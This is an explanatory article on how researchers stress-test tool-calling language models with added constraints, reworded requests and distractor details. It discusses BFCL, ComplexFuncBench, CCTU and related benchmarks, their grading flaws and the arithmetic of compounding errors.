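# Stress-testing tool-calling language models with added constraints, reworded requests and irrelevant details

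## Tool calls, their grading and three ways to alter a request

Tool calling, also called function calling, lets a language model operate other software. The model writes a tool call, a short structured text that names a tool and gives argument values, and a separate program reads the call and carries out the action. Assistants use tool calls to reserve tables, look up flights or change records in a company's database, and a single wrong value can make them book the wrong evening or overwrite the wrong record.

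Researchers measure tool calling with benchmarks, which are sets of requests paired with correct calls worked out in advance. Many models now do well on them when the requests are short and plain. A stress test makes the same requests harder by adding a condition the call must respect, rewording the request, or inserting details irrelevant to the call.

### From request to tool call

For each item, the model receives a request and a toolset. The request is the message a user would send (papers often call it a "query"), and the toolset is all the tools available for that request. Each tool has a schema that lists its name, purpose and arguments, along with each argument's type and whether it is required. The model chooses a tool, then fills in each argument with a value from the request. This second step is called slot filling.

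Take a tool that books restaurant tables:

```
book_table(restaurant, party_size, date, time, seating, notes)
```

The first four arguments are required. The party size is a whole number and the other three are text. The last two are optional: seating takes "indoor" or "outdoor", and notes takes any message for the restaurant. A user writes, "Book a table for two at Luigi's on Friday at 7 pm." The expected call, meaning the call that the benchmark counts as correct, is then:

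```
book_table(restaurant="Luigi's", party_size=2, date="Friday", time="7 pm")
```

Even here a model can make several mistakes. It may pick the tool for cancelling bookings, if the toolset has one. It may leave out the date, write the party size as the word "two" where the schema requires a number, or fill in a seating preference that the user never expressed. A grader, which is either a program or another model, compares the call with the expected one and passes or fails it. The expected call usually comes with a list of acceptable values for each argument, because "19:00" and "7 pm" mean the same time.

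### The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard

Much of the work on altered requests builds on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a benchmark from the University of California, Berkeley. In *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (2025), its developers, Patil, Mao and colleagues, describe it as the de facto standard for evaluating function calls. According to the project's software page, Gorilla's *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, version 1 covered single requests, version 2 added "live" data from companies and open-source contributors, version 3 added multi-turn conversations, and version 4, the current one, added web search, memory and sensitivity to format.

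The groups have very different weights in the overall score. The weights below come from *BFCL-v4*, a manual page for EvalScope, a software library that runs the benchmark.

| Group | What the model faces | Share of overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Non-live | Single requests that the benchmark's authors wrote | 10% |
| Live | Single requests that users contributed | 10% |
| Irrelevance | Requests that no tool in the toolset fits, so that the right answer is no call | 10% |
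| Multi-turn | Scripted conversations in simulated environments | 30% |
| Agentic | Web search and memory tasks | 40% |

The restaurant booking would belong to the first two groups. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) counts 1,150 and 1,351 items in these groups in version 3. Some items offer one tool and need one call, while others require the model to choose among several tools or make several calls at once. The two groups together supply only a fifth of the version 4 score, so a model's leaderboard rank is a poor guide to how well it handles a plain request. *Agent-Reflex* (2026) points out that a model can score near the maximum on the non-live group and still fail the multi-turn one.

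BFCL grades a single call by turning it into an abstract syntax tree, the representation that compilers use for program code. The tree keeps the tool's name, the arguments and their values, and drops punctuation and spacing. The grader checks the name first, then the arguments and their types, then the values. *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* (2026) explains that this method allows a different order of arguments and different formatting but is strict about types. A call can therefore list the time before the restaurant and pass, but it fails if the party size is "2" in quotation marks, because that is text. *Reasoning through Exploration* (2025) adds that list items must be in the expected order and that, where a request needs several calls, one wrong call fails them all.

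The grading uses no language model, so it takes little compute and is repeatable, but someone has to think of every acceptable value beforehand. In one BFCL item, the user asks about the humidity in "Miami,Florida" over the next seven days, and the grader accepts "Miami", "Miami, Florida" or "FL" as the location. Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor (2025), in *On the Robustness of Agentic Function Calling*, reworded the request to say "Miami,FL". Models then gave the location as "Miami, FL", which any weather service would accept, but the grader marked it wrong because that spelling was not on the list.

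Other benchmarks are more lenient. *CONFETTI* (2025) also compares syntax trees, but it scores text values by how close their meaning is to the reference and requires an exact match for everything else. Such a grader would probably accept "Miami, FL", but it might also give much of the credit to a booking at the wrong branch of Luigi's.

### Why researchers alter benchmark requests

One reason is that plain requests no longer separate models well. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) reports that Qwen3-4B, an open model small enough to run on a laptop, gets about 95 percent of BFCL's simple Python requests right. At that level, a few faulty items can decide which of two models scores higher. Scores are near the ceiling only on this part of the benchmark. Stanford AIMS's catalogue entry *BFCL* lists the benchmark as a whole as not saturated, and BFCL's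 developers wrote in 2025 that the best models excelled at single-turn calls but that memory and long-horizon reasoning remained open problems.

A second worry is contamination, which occurs when a benchmark's test items, or close copies of them, were in a model's training data. The model may then recall an answer that it could not have worked out, and its score overstates its ability. BFCL is exposed to this because its requests and answers are both public, with the answers in a neighbouring folder of the same dataset, as the file layout in NVIDIA's *BFCL Evaluations* shows. The developers apparently considered the problem too. A summary of a recorded talk, Summify's *[Paper Club] Berkeley Function Calling Paper Club!*, says that version 2's user-contributed data addresses it. But those items have also been public for some time, and being public does not by itself show that any particular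 model memorised them.

Altered requests differ in how well they expose contamination. Adding a constraint to the booking, such as outdoor seating, makes the published answer wrong, so a model that repeats it from memory fails. Rewording the request leaves the published answer correct, so a model that has memorised the item can still pass. A good score on reworded requests therefore does not rule out contamination, nor does a bad score prove it, since a model that never saw the test items may also be sensitive to wording.

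Users also write differently from test authors. They make typing errors, ramble, and leave the point to the end. In *AgentRobustBench*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) matched each of their alterations to a fault that developers had reported in deployed software or to a published study. In one such report, a misspelling in a user's message ended up in the name of a nonexistent tool, and the program crashed. Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor argue for concentrating on the user's side because developers can improve the tool descriptions they write but have no comparable control over how people phrase their requests.

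### Three alterations of one booking

A variant is an altered version of a benchmark request, which researchers keep paired with its original. The restaurant booking gives these:

| Alteration | Request | Expected call |
|---|---|---|
| None | Book a table for two at Luigi's on Friday at 7 pm. | `book_table(restaurant="Luigi's", party_size=2, date="Friday", time="7 pm")` |
| Added argument constraint | Book an outdoor table for two at Luigi's on Friday at 7 pm. | The same, with `seating="outdoor"` added |
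| Rewording | Could you reserve Luigi's for two people, Friday at 7 in the evening? | Unchanged |
| Distractor detail | Six of us had lunch at Marco's on Tuesday. Book a table for two at Luigi's on Friday at 7 pm. | Unchanged |

An argument constraint is a condition in the request that fixes or limits the value of an argument. Rewording puts the same request in other words and keeps every value the call needs. A distractor detail is information that should not affect the call, although it may look relevant. The sentence about Marco's contains another restaurant, another number of people and another day, and a model could copy any of them by mistake.

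The added constraint is an answer-changing alteration. The original call could now seat the couple indoors, so the benchmark needs a new expected call. Most constraints change the call, which is normally why they are added, but some do not. For example, a user who has already asked for 7 pm changes nothing by adding that the booking must be for the evening. Rewording and distractor details are answer-preserving, so the original expected call is still correct.

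The difference matters as soon as anyone tries to interpret a lower score. Researchers usually begin with the paired drop, which is the accuracy on the original requests minus the accuracy on their variants, computed over the same items. (A stricter figure, reliable@k, gives credit for an item only if the model passes all k versions of it.)

When an alteration changes the correct answer, a drop in accuracy between the original request and the altered one may only mean that the task got harder. Suppose a model gets each argument right 98 percent of the time, with independent errors. It will get about 92.2 percent of four-argument calls right, and about 90.4 percent of five-argument calls. Adding a fifth argument for the outdoor table lowers its success rate by almost two points, although it is as accurate on each argument as before. Real errors are unlikely to be fully independent, but an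 extra argument still lowers the success rate wherever a single wrong value fails the whole call. Before concluding that models handle constraints badly, a researcher needs to know how much of the drop comes from the extra argument.

This allowance does not apply when the correct answer stays the same. If a model books the right table for the plain request but the wrong one when the request also mentions Tuesday's lunch, it was able to produce the correct call and did not. That suggests inconsistency only if the variant and the grader are both sound, and even then a model whose output varies from run to run will fail some items by chance.

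A variant is unsound when the alteration changes more than its author intended. Rewording a request as "Get us into Luigi's after work on Friday" drops the time and the number of people, which no model could recover. Adding a distractor can also change the request, though less obviously. An author might add "It's our anniversary" as an irrelevant detail, but the tool has an argument for notes to the restaurant, and many human assistants would pass the news on. A grader that fails the model for doing so penalizes a reasonable reading of the request.

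The grader can spoil the comparison even when the variant is sound, as happened with the Miami request. Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor attribute most of the failures that followed their rewording to the grader's incomplete lists. Rewording is especially likely to expose this fault because it makes models produce spellings that the original item's writers had no reason to expect.

BFCL's grading of conversations has its own problems. For *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues had three experts review one model's handling of 200 tasks from version 4, and the experts disagreed with the official verdict on 40 of them. The faults the paper describes include failing a model over punctuation, or over parts of the simulated environment that were irrelevant to the task. These examples come from multi-turn conversations, where the grader compares the state of that environment,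 so the one-in-five rate may not apply to the matching of single calls.

Liu and Han (2026), in *Asking Earns Nothing*, found a more basic gap in the same part of the benchmark. Some of its conversations are copies of others with a needed value or tool removed at one turn. At that turn, the model should make no call and instead ask for what is missing or say that it cannot proceed. The grader skips the turn, so a model is not penalized for guessing there. Liu and Han used 223 pairs of complete and incomplete turns to check whether each of seven models acted when it had what it needed and held back when it did not. Gpt-5.4 came first by that measure, at 80.7 percent, but sixth by the official score on the same 223 altered items.

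## Adding constraints that change the arguments

When a user asks for an outdoor table, the model has to fill one more argument, whose value appears almost word for word in the request. Other constraints can require the model to calculate the booking time or find the only time that satisfies two limits. Whoever writes the variant then has to work out the same answer.

### Six kinds of argument constraint

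Argument constraints differ in how closely the correct value matches the wording of the request. The examples below start from "Book a table for two at Luigi's on Friday at 7 pm". The last one replaces 7 pm with limits on the time.

| What the model must do | Constraint | Change to the expected call |
|---|---|---|
| Copy a further value | Add the note "nut allergy". | `notes="nut allergy"` |
| Fill an optional argument | We'd like to eat in the garden. | `seating="outdoor"` |
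| Convert a unit or format | Give them the time on the 24-hour clock. | `time="19:00"`, and no other spelling |
| Compute a value | My parents are coming as well, so add two people. | `party_size=4` |
| Obey a condition | Put us outside if we start before 8 pm, otherwise inside. | `seating="outdoor"` |
| Satisfy several limits at once | Sittings last 90 minutes, we must leave by 8.45 pm, and we want an outdoor table at the latest possible start. | `time="7:15 pm"`, `seating="outdoor"` |

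Copying the note is easy because the user says what to write and where. The garden table is less obvious because the user never mentions a seating argument and the schema does not require one, so a model that omits the argument still produces a valid call. *MultiCAT-Bench* (Vyatkin, Poptsov et al., 2026) tested ten models on 3,789 cases and found that whether arguments were optional changed accuracy by an average factor of 1.37, compared with 1.22 for the number of arguments in the tool.

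A format constraint usually keeps the meaning of the call the same but allows fewer argument values. It can also be placed in the schema instead of the request. *Instruction-Following Evaluation in Function Calling for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a benchmark that puts formatting rules in the description of one text argument and checks the value with a program. Some of its schemas come from BFCL. Adding a rule this way changes the tool, so a user would never see the rule that the model broke.

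When the model must compute a value, the correct answer no longer appears in the request, so a model that copies the first number it finds will book for two people instead of four. A condition adds another possible error, because the model must first decide whether the condition holds. A model that ignores the condition will still be right some of the time, and testing only the "outside" branch cannot distinguish it from a model that checked the time. A second variant with the starting time changed to 8.30 pm would show the difference between them.

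### Deriving the new expected call

The last row of the table, written out as a full request, might read: "Book an outdoor table for two at Luigi's on Friday. Each sitting lasts 90 minutes and we have to leave by 8.45 pm. Give us the latest start that allows a full sitting."

The restaurant, date and number of people carry over from the original call. "Outdoor" fills the seating argument. For the time, let *s* be the start. The sitting must end by 20:45, so *s* + 1 h 30 min ≤ 20:45, which gives *s* ≤ 19:15. The user wants the latest start, so *s* = 19:15:

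```
book_table(restaurant="Luigi's", party_size=2, date="Friday", time="7:15 pm", seating="outdoor")
```

The grader should also accept "19:15", since this request sets no format.

This is the only correct answer because of how the request is worded. Without "latest", any start up to 7.15 pm would be correct. A list of acceptable spellings could not cover every such time, so the grader would need to check whether the time falls in the permitted range. If the author left "at 7 pm" in the request, the user would be asking for two different times. The author also has to decide beforehand whether to accept a call that puts "must leave by 8.45 pm" in the notes, which a careful assistant might do.

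The wrong answers are worth keeping because they point to different faults. A booking for 8.45 pm suggests the model copied the only clock time in the request. One for 10.15 pm suggests it added the 90 minutes instead of subtracting them. A booking for 7 pm meets the deadline, but the model may have ignored "latest" or repeated the answer from a memorised copy of the original benchmark item.

Language models have written constraints of this sort since at least 2023, when Can Xu and colleagues described Evol-Instruct in their paper on the WizardLM model. They prompted a model to rewrite simple instructions into harder ones, for example by adding a constraint or more reasoning steps, and repeated this for several rounds. Because the output was training data, a model could write the response to each new instruction. A benchmark, however, needs a correct call established before the test begins.

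One way to get the new answer is to have a model write it together with the request. *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (2026) describes a training-data procedure in which a model swaps the entities in a request and returns each new request with a matching call. Swapping a city or name takes little more than find and replace. For the 90-minute sitting, the model that writes the answer has to do the same subtraction as the model under test, and if it makes a mistake, the benchmark will mark correct answers as wrong.

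### How errors compound

Adding one argument, as with the outdoor table, lowers the score slightly, but adding several lowers it much more. If a model gets each value right with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, it gets all *n* values right with probability *pⁿ*. At *p* = 0.97, a two-value call is right 94 percent of the time (0.97² ≈ 0.941) and a six-value call 83 percent (0.97⁶ ≈ 0.833), a drop of nearly 11 points.

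Even if errors are not independent, compounding can lower accuracy only so far. With six values and a 3 percent error rate on each, at most 18 percent of calls can contain an error, which happens when no call contains two. If all the errors fall in the same calls, only 3 percent fail. The model's accuracy must therefore lie between 82 and 97 percent. If it scores 70 percent instead, its average error rate per value has risen to at least 5 percent, and compounding cannot fully explain the drop. The added values may be harder than the old ones, or the longer request may have made the old ones harder too. Only a grader that reports each argument separately can show which. A researcher can also avoid part of the problem by changing the value of an existing constraint, as some instruction-following tests do, so that both requests contain the same number of values.

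The same arithmetic applies when one request needs several calls. Vyatkin and colleagues found that the number of calls affected accuracy more than any other category in their benchmark, cutting it by an average factor of 1.59. *Towards Reliable Benchmarking* (2025), which generates artificial tasks of controlled length, reports that even GPT-5 struggled with longer sequences of calls.

### ComplexFuncBench and inferred values

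*ComplexFuncBench* (Zhong, Du and colleagues, January 2025) is an early benchmark of constrained calls of this kind. It contains 1,000 travel requests that need tools from a set of 43 from Booking.com, covering hotels, flights, car hire, attractions and taxis. In a typical request, a user wants a few hotels with a pool and free wifi. The hotel search's filter argument takes codes that don't appear in the request, so the model must first call another tool to get the list of filters and then pass "facility::433, facility::107" to the search. On average, a request takes about five calls in just over three steps.

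GPT-4o drafted the first 1,000 requests and their calls, with many errors. A senior annotator corrected 100 of them, finding the shortest sequence of calls that met each request. The annotators also deleted some of the tools' output so that each request had a single right answer. For example, a search for New York might return separate location codes for downtown and the airports, and they kept only one. GPT-4o then produced nine more versions of each request with different places, numbers and constraints, and junior annotators filled in the new values. All ten versions need the same sequence of tools, so the benchmark has 1,000 requests but only 100 underlying tasks. A model that cannot plan one of those sequences is likely to fail all ten versions.

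The grader is less strict than BFCL's. It passes a call that is identical to the expected one, gets the same response from the tool, or is equivalent according to GPT-4o, such as one with "NY" instead of "New York". After a wrong call, the model receives an error message and may try again.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 61.0 percent of the tasks, GPT-4o 60.5 percent and GLM-4-Long 57.1 percent. Qwen2.5-72B was the best open model at 40.1 percent, while the much larger Llama-3.1-405B completed 4.0 percent. Zhong and colleagues attribute the failures to calls in the wrong order and invented argument values. GPT-4o got 80.55 percent of individual calls right. If its errors had been independent, it would have completed about a third of tasks that need five calls. It completed nearly twice that share, so its errors must have been concentrated in some of the tasks, as one would expect when a failed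 call can block the calls that depend on it.

Zhong and colleagues found that wrong argument values made up a large share of the errors in all four models they examined, up to 78.8 percent for Qwen2.5-72B. Many of these were in the hotel filters and in the argument for flights with several stops, where the model has to combine the user's dates with airport codes from an earlier response. Stopping too soon made up 21.0 percent of GPT-4o's errors and 19.7 percent of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. Omitted arguments were a problem mainly for GLM-4-Long, where they made up 11.0 percent of errors.

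These results do not isolate the effect of constraints, because the requests also involve several steps, long tool responses and, in some cases, argument values of almost 600 characters. There are no versions of the same requests without the constraints, so nobody can calculate how much adding them lowers performance.

Newer models score much higher. Google's *Model Evaluation* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, a voice model, scored 90.8 percent on a spoken version of the benchmark, compared with 71.5 percent for the model it replaced. Google converted the written requests to synthetic speech and kept the published scoring method, so the model also had to recognize every date and place name correctly. OpenAI's gpt-realtime scored 66.5 percent on function calls in the same benchmark, according to The Decoder's *Google's updated Gemini 2.5 Flash Native Audio handles complex voice tasks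 better*.

Public rankings are out of date. In June 2026, the LLM Stats ranking for *ComplexFuncBench* still had GPT-4o first with 66.5 percent and GPT-4.1 second with 65.5 percent. It covered only seven models, all with developer-reported scores, and omitted Google's voice model, so it is a poor guide to what current models can do. By Google's figures, the best current models fail fewer than one in ten of these tasks, and the benchmark is becoming less useful for distinguishing between them.

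### CCTU and rules about the process

Models score much lower on a benchmark from March 2026 that adds constraints to existing items. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CCTU*, sorted constraints on tool use into 12 categories and grouped these in four dimensions:

| Dimension | Categories |
|---|---|
| Resource | Number of exchanges with the environment; total number of tool calls; number of calls to a particular tool |
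| Behaviour | Order of calls; tools that must run together; number of calls made at once |
| Toolset | Tools and arguments that exist; required arguments; argument types |
| Response | Length, format and content of the final reply |

The constrained questions are based on FTRL, a set of 200 questions with known answers, an average of about nine tools each, and no explicit constraints. One question asks whether a certain monument is older than the invention of the telephone, and identifies the monument only through a chain of clues that begins with a philosopher. In the constrained version, the model may call the tool for identifying philosophers at most once, must call it before the tool for historical figures, and must end its answer with a full stop. These rules are in the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions to the model, rather than in the user's question.

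#### Building around a reference solution

Ye and colleagues first had a language model, Qwen3-32B, solve each question with extra help, including the tools' code. They used its solution as a reference. If the reference obeys a rule, then at least one sequence of calls can satisfy that rule.

The model then went through the constraint categories outside the toolset dimension and added each with a probability of one half, keeping it consistent with the reference. It skipped categories that made no sense for the question, such as the order of calls when only one call is needed. Next, it checked for conflicts between the constraints and sent faulty items back for revision. Finally, it wrote background for the task and a short program to test each constraint. The finished items average seven categories of constraint and 4,754 tokens, the word fragments that models process.

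Six graduate students reviewed the items and the checking programs until two reviewers in a row found no fault. They revised 44 items and the checking programs for 54 items. One item allowed only one call to a tool that the model needed twice, once for each of two appliances. Another required a reply in pure JSON, a format for structured data, that also ended with a full stop, which is impossible. A third required at least three exchanges for a one-step question, because the reference solution had included failed attempts. So a reference solution does not guarantee a sensible constraint, and an automatic pipeline without human review would have passed some tasks that no model could complete. One faulty checking program accepted a reply as Markdown, a simple formatting language, only if it contained a heading, a list and emphasised text.

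#### Scores and violations

During the test, the checking programs run after every step. If the model breaks a constraint, it gets a detailed explanation and can try again. Ye and colleagues report two scores. The solve rate counts a task if the model answered every part and eventually met every constraint. The perfect solve rate also requires that the model never broke a constraint. They tested nine leading models of early 2026, with and without extended reasoning before each step ("thinking"), and averaged the scores over three runs.

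| Model | Solve rate, thinking | Perfect solve rate, thinking | Perfect solve rate, no thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 24.50% | 18.17% | 16.00% |
| GPT-5.1 | 22.83% | 16.50% | 14.17% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.17% | 14.83% | 15.50% |
| Seed-2.0-Pro | 20.33% | 14.83% | 10.00% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 24.83% | 10.67% | 7.00% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 19.33% | 10.50% | 10.17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 18.00% | 9.00% | 6.50% |
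| OpenAI o3 | 11.83% | 8.17% | 8.00% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 21.33% | 7.67% | 10.67% |

No model reached 20 percent on the strict measure. The order near the top is uncertain because GPT-5.2 leads GPT-5.1 by only 1.7 points, less than the standard deviation of 2.8 across GPT-5.1's three runs. GPT-5.2 broke fewer rules than Claude Opus 4.6 but seldom recovered when it did. Claude Opus 4.6 corrected many of its violations, which put it well ahead on the lenient measure.

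Every model violated at least one constraint in more than half of the cases, and DeepSeek-V3.2 did so in 86.83 percent. Of the resource constraints, models had the most trouble with the limit on the total number of tool calls. Ye and colleagues suspect that training rewards models for reaching an answer by trial and error, however many calls it takes. In the final reply, models tended to summarise the tool results and leave out details that the instructions required.

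Although the feedback specified exactly which rule the model had broken, only Claude Opus 4.6 corrected more than 60 percent of its errors, at 65.36 percent. OpenAI o3 corrected only 18.57 percent.

Thinking raised the strict score for seven of the nine models. Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than a point, which is within the variation between runs, but Kimi K2.5 lost three points. Ye and colleagues examined cases from both models and found that thinking sometimes led them to rewrite argument values given in the prompt, or to change correct values while trying to fix a wrong one. In one case, Kimi K2.5 had to find where a clash took place. Without thinking, it succeeded by trying the two countries named in the question, but with thinking it guessed other places and never found the answer.

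#### How little of it concerns arguments

Nine of the 12 categories govern how the model goes about the task or how it words the final reply. Only the toolset dimension concerns arguments, and Ye and colleagues did not add those constraints: they were already in the tools' documentation. Nor do they test whether a value is the one that the user wanted. A call that books Luigi's for 8.45 pm, when the party should start at 7.15 pm, names a real tool, includes every required argument and gives each the right type. It would pass all three toolset checks. (Constrained decoding, which restricts a model's output to what the schema allows, would let it through as well.)

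The low scores are therefore evidence that models have trouble obeying many rules at once while using tools, but weak evidence about argument constraints, since models violated toolset constraints less often than those in other dimensions and corrected a relatively high share of these violations. Some of the difficulty also comes from the original questions. The results cover only the constrained versions, so they do not show how many of the same 200 questions each model would have answered without the added rules.

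### Separating wrong arguments from missing tools

A model may fail a constrained request because it mishandled the constraint, chose the wrong tool, or never called one. A grader has to record these errors separately to identify which one occurred.

*HammerBench* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) tested models on requests to a phone assistant, using 1,063 tools based on the functions of popular apps. It measured how often a model named the right tool, and how often it invented an argument, left one out or gave a wrong value. At the end of conversations in which the user had supplied every detail, GPT-4o invented arguments 6.56 percent of the time, omitted them 8.82 percent of the time and got values wrong 8.41 percent of the time. The other nine models invented arguments more often than they got values wrong. In ComplexFuncBench, by contrast, wrong values dominated, probably because its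 travel requests leave the model to infer values that HammerBench users mostly state outright.

HammerBench also compares altered conversations with their unaltered versions, which is rare for alterations that change the answer. In some of the altered conversations, the user changes a value before the model has carried out the call, for instance by moving a date from June to July. Wang and colleagues measured progress, the share of a conversation that a model completes before its first mistake. Progress barely changed for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and fell by between 1 and 5 points for the other eight models. When the user changed a value after the call, progress fell by 6 to 12 points for all ten models, most of all for GPT-4o. Wang and colleagues suggest that models treat the task as finished once they have completed a call, and disregard what the user said earlier. The extra turn also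 gives a model one more chance to fail, so the change of value may not account for the whole drop.

In MultiCAT-Bench, the models' main problem was leaving out calls that the request needed, and they almost never picked a wrong tool. Averaged over the benchmark's categories, they produced about 81 percent of the expected tool names, and 99.8 percent of the names they produced were correct. They produced 90.4 percent of the expected arguments, and 93 percent of the arguments they produced were correct.

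Newer models still have this problem. Xu, Julius and colleagues (2026), in *PluginEval*, tested five on 3,000 Chinese-language items, of which 2,500 needed at least one call. They put each failure on those 2,500 into a single category, so a request with a missing tool did not also count as an argument error. That makes it possible to work out how often the arguments were wrong when the model had called every necessary tool:

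| Model | Missed a necessary tool | Wrong arguments, all requests | Wrong arguments, where no tool was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17.7% | 17.4% | 21.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.0% | 18.5% | 21.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 18.3% | 18.8% | 23.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 33.7% | 17.1% | 25.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.3% | 20.9% | 27.6% |

Over all requests, GPT-5.4 has the fewest argument errors of the five models. But it missed a tool in a third of the requests, which gave it fewer chances to get an argument wrong. When it called every tool it needed, only Qwen3-235B did worse on arguments. A study that reported only the middle column would therefore make GPT-5.4 look like the best model at handling argument constraints.

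Xu and colleagues also used a language model to sort the argument errors by kind. Date and time mistakes were the largest group for every model tested, ahead of omitted arguments and other wrong values. In a sample, three human reviewers agreed with 88 to 93 percent of the sorting model's argument-error verdicts.

The requests were graded by how many steps of inference a correct call takes. The five models succeeded on 74.5 to 93.9 percent of requests that took no inference, 31.5 to 65.3 percent of those that took one step, and 2.8 to 10.8 percent of those that took two or more. Missed tools contribute to these failures, and the three levels contain different requests, so the comparison is not paired. Still, success falls far more steeply than compounding errors from one or two extra values would explain.

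## Rewording a request so that the correct call stays the same

Rewording a request is meant to leave the task unchanged, unlike adding a constraint, where lower accuracy is unsurprising because the model has more to work out. If a model books the right table for one wording and the wrong table for another, either the model is sensitive to wording, the grader made a mistake, or the rewording accidentally changed the task.

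### What may change and what must stay

A rewording may reorder the words, use synonyms, lengthen or shorten the request, hint at what the user wants instead of asking for it, or write names, dates and numbers differently. It must keep every value the call needs, with the same precision.

| Change | Reworded request | Is the original call still correct? |
|---|---|---|
| Word order and synonyms | On Friday at 7 pm, please reserve a table at Luigi's for two. | Yes |
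| Length | Table for two, Luigi's, Friday, 7 pm. | Yes |
| Written form | Book a table for 2 at Luigi's on Fri at 19:00. | Yes, but the grader must also accept "Fri" and "19:00" |
| Directness | My wife and I would love to have dinner at Luigi's on Friday at 7 pm. | Probably |
| Precision | Get a couple of us into Luigi's next Friday, around 7. | No |

The last request still mentions a restaurant, day, time and number of people, but all except the restaurant have become vaguer. "Next Friday" may mean the Friday of the following week, "around 7" allows a booking at 6.45, and "a couple of us" might mean three people. A program that checks only whether the request still contains "Friday" and "7" would accept this rewording.

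The remark about dinner is harder to judge. Many assistants would book the table, but the user hasn't asked for anything, so replying "Shall I book it?" is also acceptable.

Careful studies therefore check that a reworded request keeps both its values and its meaning. In *Lost in the Request*, Chen, Dutt and colleagues (2026) first use a program to confirm that each new request keeps every number and every protected piece of text. A language model then judges whether the request still asks for the same thing. Two of the researchers separately labelled 120 of the results and always agreed on whether the meaning had stayed the same.

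### Nine models on 200 reworded requests

An early test found that rewording requests had little effect. Huang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *What Affects the Stability of Tool Learning?*, had GPT-3.5 write a shorter and a longer version of each of 400 requests from ToolBench, a benchmark built on real web services. Two master's students rated the new versions 98 percent similar to the originals. In two sets of 200 requests each, GPT-3.5's success rate fell by 2.5 to 4.5 points. The success rate of DeepSeek's model fell by 2 or 3 points in three comparisons and by 9 in the fourth, from 41 to 32 percent with the longer requests.

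Only that last drop was statistically significant, and Huang and colleagues concluded that models are relatively stable when users phrase requests differently. But performance fell in all eight comparisons, and with 200 requests in each, a real loss of three or four points is hard to tell from chance.

In April 2025, Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor reported much larger drops. They took 200 items from one of BFCL's harder single-turn test sets and had Llama 3.1 70B reword the requests. For example, a request for the value of a $200,000 property that depreciates by 3 percent a year became one about an asset that "loses 3 percent of its worth each year". One of the two researchers read 50 rewordings and found none that changed the meaning or lost a value. The researchers also ran the original requests with a larger toolset.

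| Model | Original | Reworded request | Relative drop | Larger toolset | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.965 | 0.825 | 14.5% | 0.925 | 4.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.945 | 0.785 | 16.9% | 0.905 | 4.2% |
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | 0.965 | 0.835 | 13.5% | 0.950 | 1.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.975 | 0.850 | 12.8% | 0.965 | 1.0% |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 0.945 | 0.770 | 18.5% | 0.870 | 7.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.925 | 0.765 | 17.3% | 0.870 | 5.9% |
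| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.915 | 0.845 | 7.7% | 0.890 | 2.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.925 | 0.765 | 17.3% | 0.870 | 5.9% |
| o1-mini | 0.905 | 0.770 | 14.9% | 0.885 | 2.2% |

The relative drops in the table are calculated from the accuracies. The paper reports drops of 11 and 2 percent for Claude 3.5 Haiku, which do not match the accuracies in its row. Those accuracies are identical to GPT-4o mini's, so the mistake may be in the accuracies rather than the reported drops.

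Accuracy ranged from 0.905 to 0.975 on the original requests and from 0.765 to 0.850 on the reworded ones. The average paired drop was about 14 percentage points. Taken at face value, rewording makes roughly one request in seven fail.

### How much of the drop came from the grader

Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor conclude that most of the failures came from the evaluation method. Many of the rewordings changed how a name was written, as in the Miami request, where BFCL's grader did not accept the new spelling. Between 70 and 90 percent of the errors were mismatched argument values.

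That conclusion is probably right, but the figure does not fully prove it. A mismatched value can also be wrong, and the paper does not report how many mismatches a person would have accepted. The grader's share of the errors is therefore at most 70 to 90 percent. If the grader was wrong about every mismatch, a 14-point drop would shrink to between one and four points.

Other results make a loss of that size plausible. Huang and colleagues counted a task as a success if the model used every tool the task required, so the spelling of a value did not affect the score. Most of the drops they found were between 2 and 4.5 points. Zhou and colleagues also found only small losses from rewording.

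The larger toolset produced a smaller drop, but this drop is better evidence of a real weakness because the requests had not changed and the accepted values still fitted them. To expand the toolsets, Llama 3.1 70B wrote requests that were related to each original request but different from it, and CodeLlama-13B wrote tools to serve them. Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor filtered out tools that duplicated an original one. The average toolset grew from 2.7 tools to 5.6.

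When a user asked for Manchester United's ranking in the Premier League, one model called a new tool that returns the whole league table instead of the tool that looks up a single team. Depending on the model, choosing the wrong tool accounted for 23 to 56 percent of these failures and wrong arguments for 23 to 71 percent. In a few cases, a model that had failed with the original tools succeeded with the larger set. The extra tools were no help with those requests, so some of the new failures and new successes are probably due to chance.

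### Matching by meaning

Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor suggest that the grader compare the meanings of two values instead of their spellings. It could measure the similarity of their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, or use a language model to decide whether the values match. They did not try either method on BFCL.

The idea has worked for ordinary questions. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) compared graders on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, using several wordings of the prompt. The accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 had a standard deviation of 0.28 across wordings when a program extracted answers by rigid rules, and 0.005 when a language model judged them. Well-designed rules gave results about as steady as the judge's, so the larger variation came from badly designed rules.

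Grading tool calls by similarity is riskier because an argument can take almost any value and small differences matter. A similarity threshold loose enough to accept "Miami, FL" may also accept "Miami, OK", a real city over a thousand miles away, or mistake "7 am" for "7 pm".

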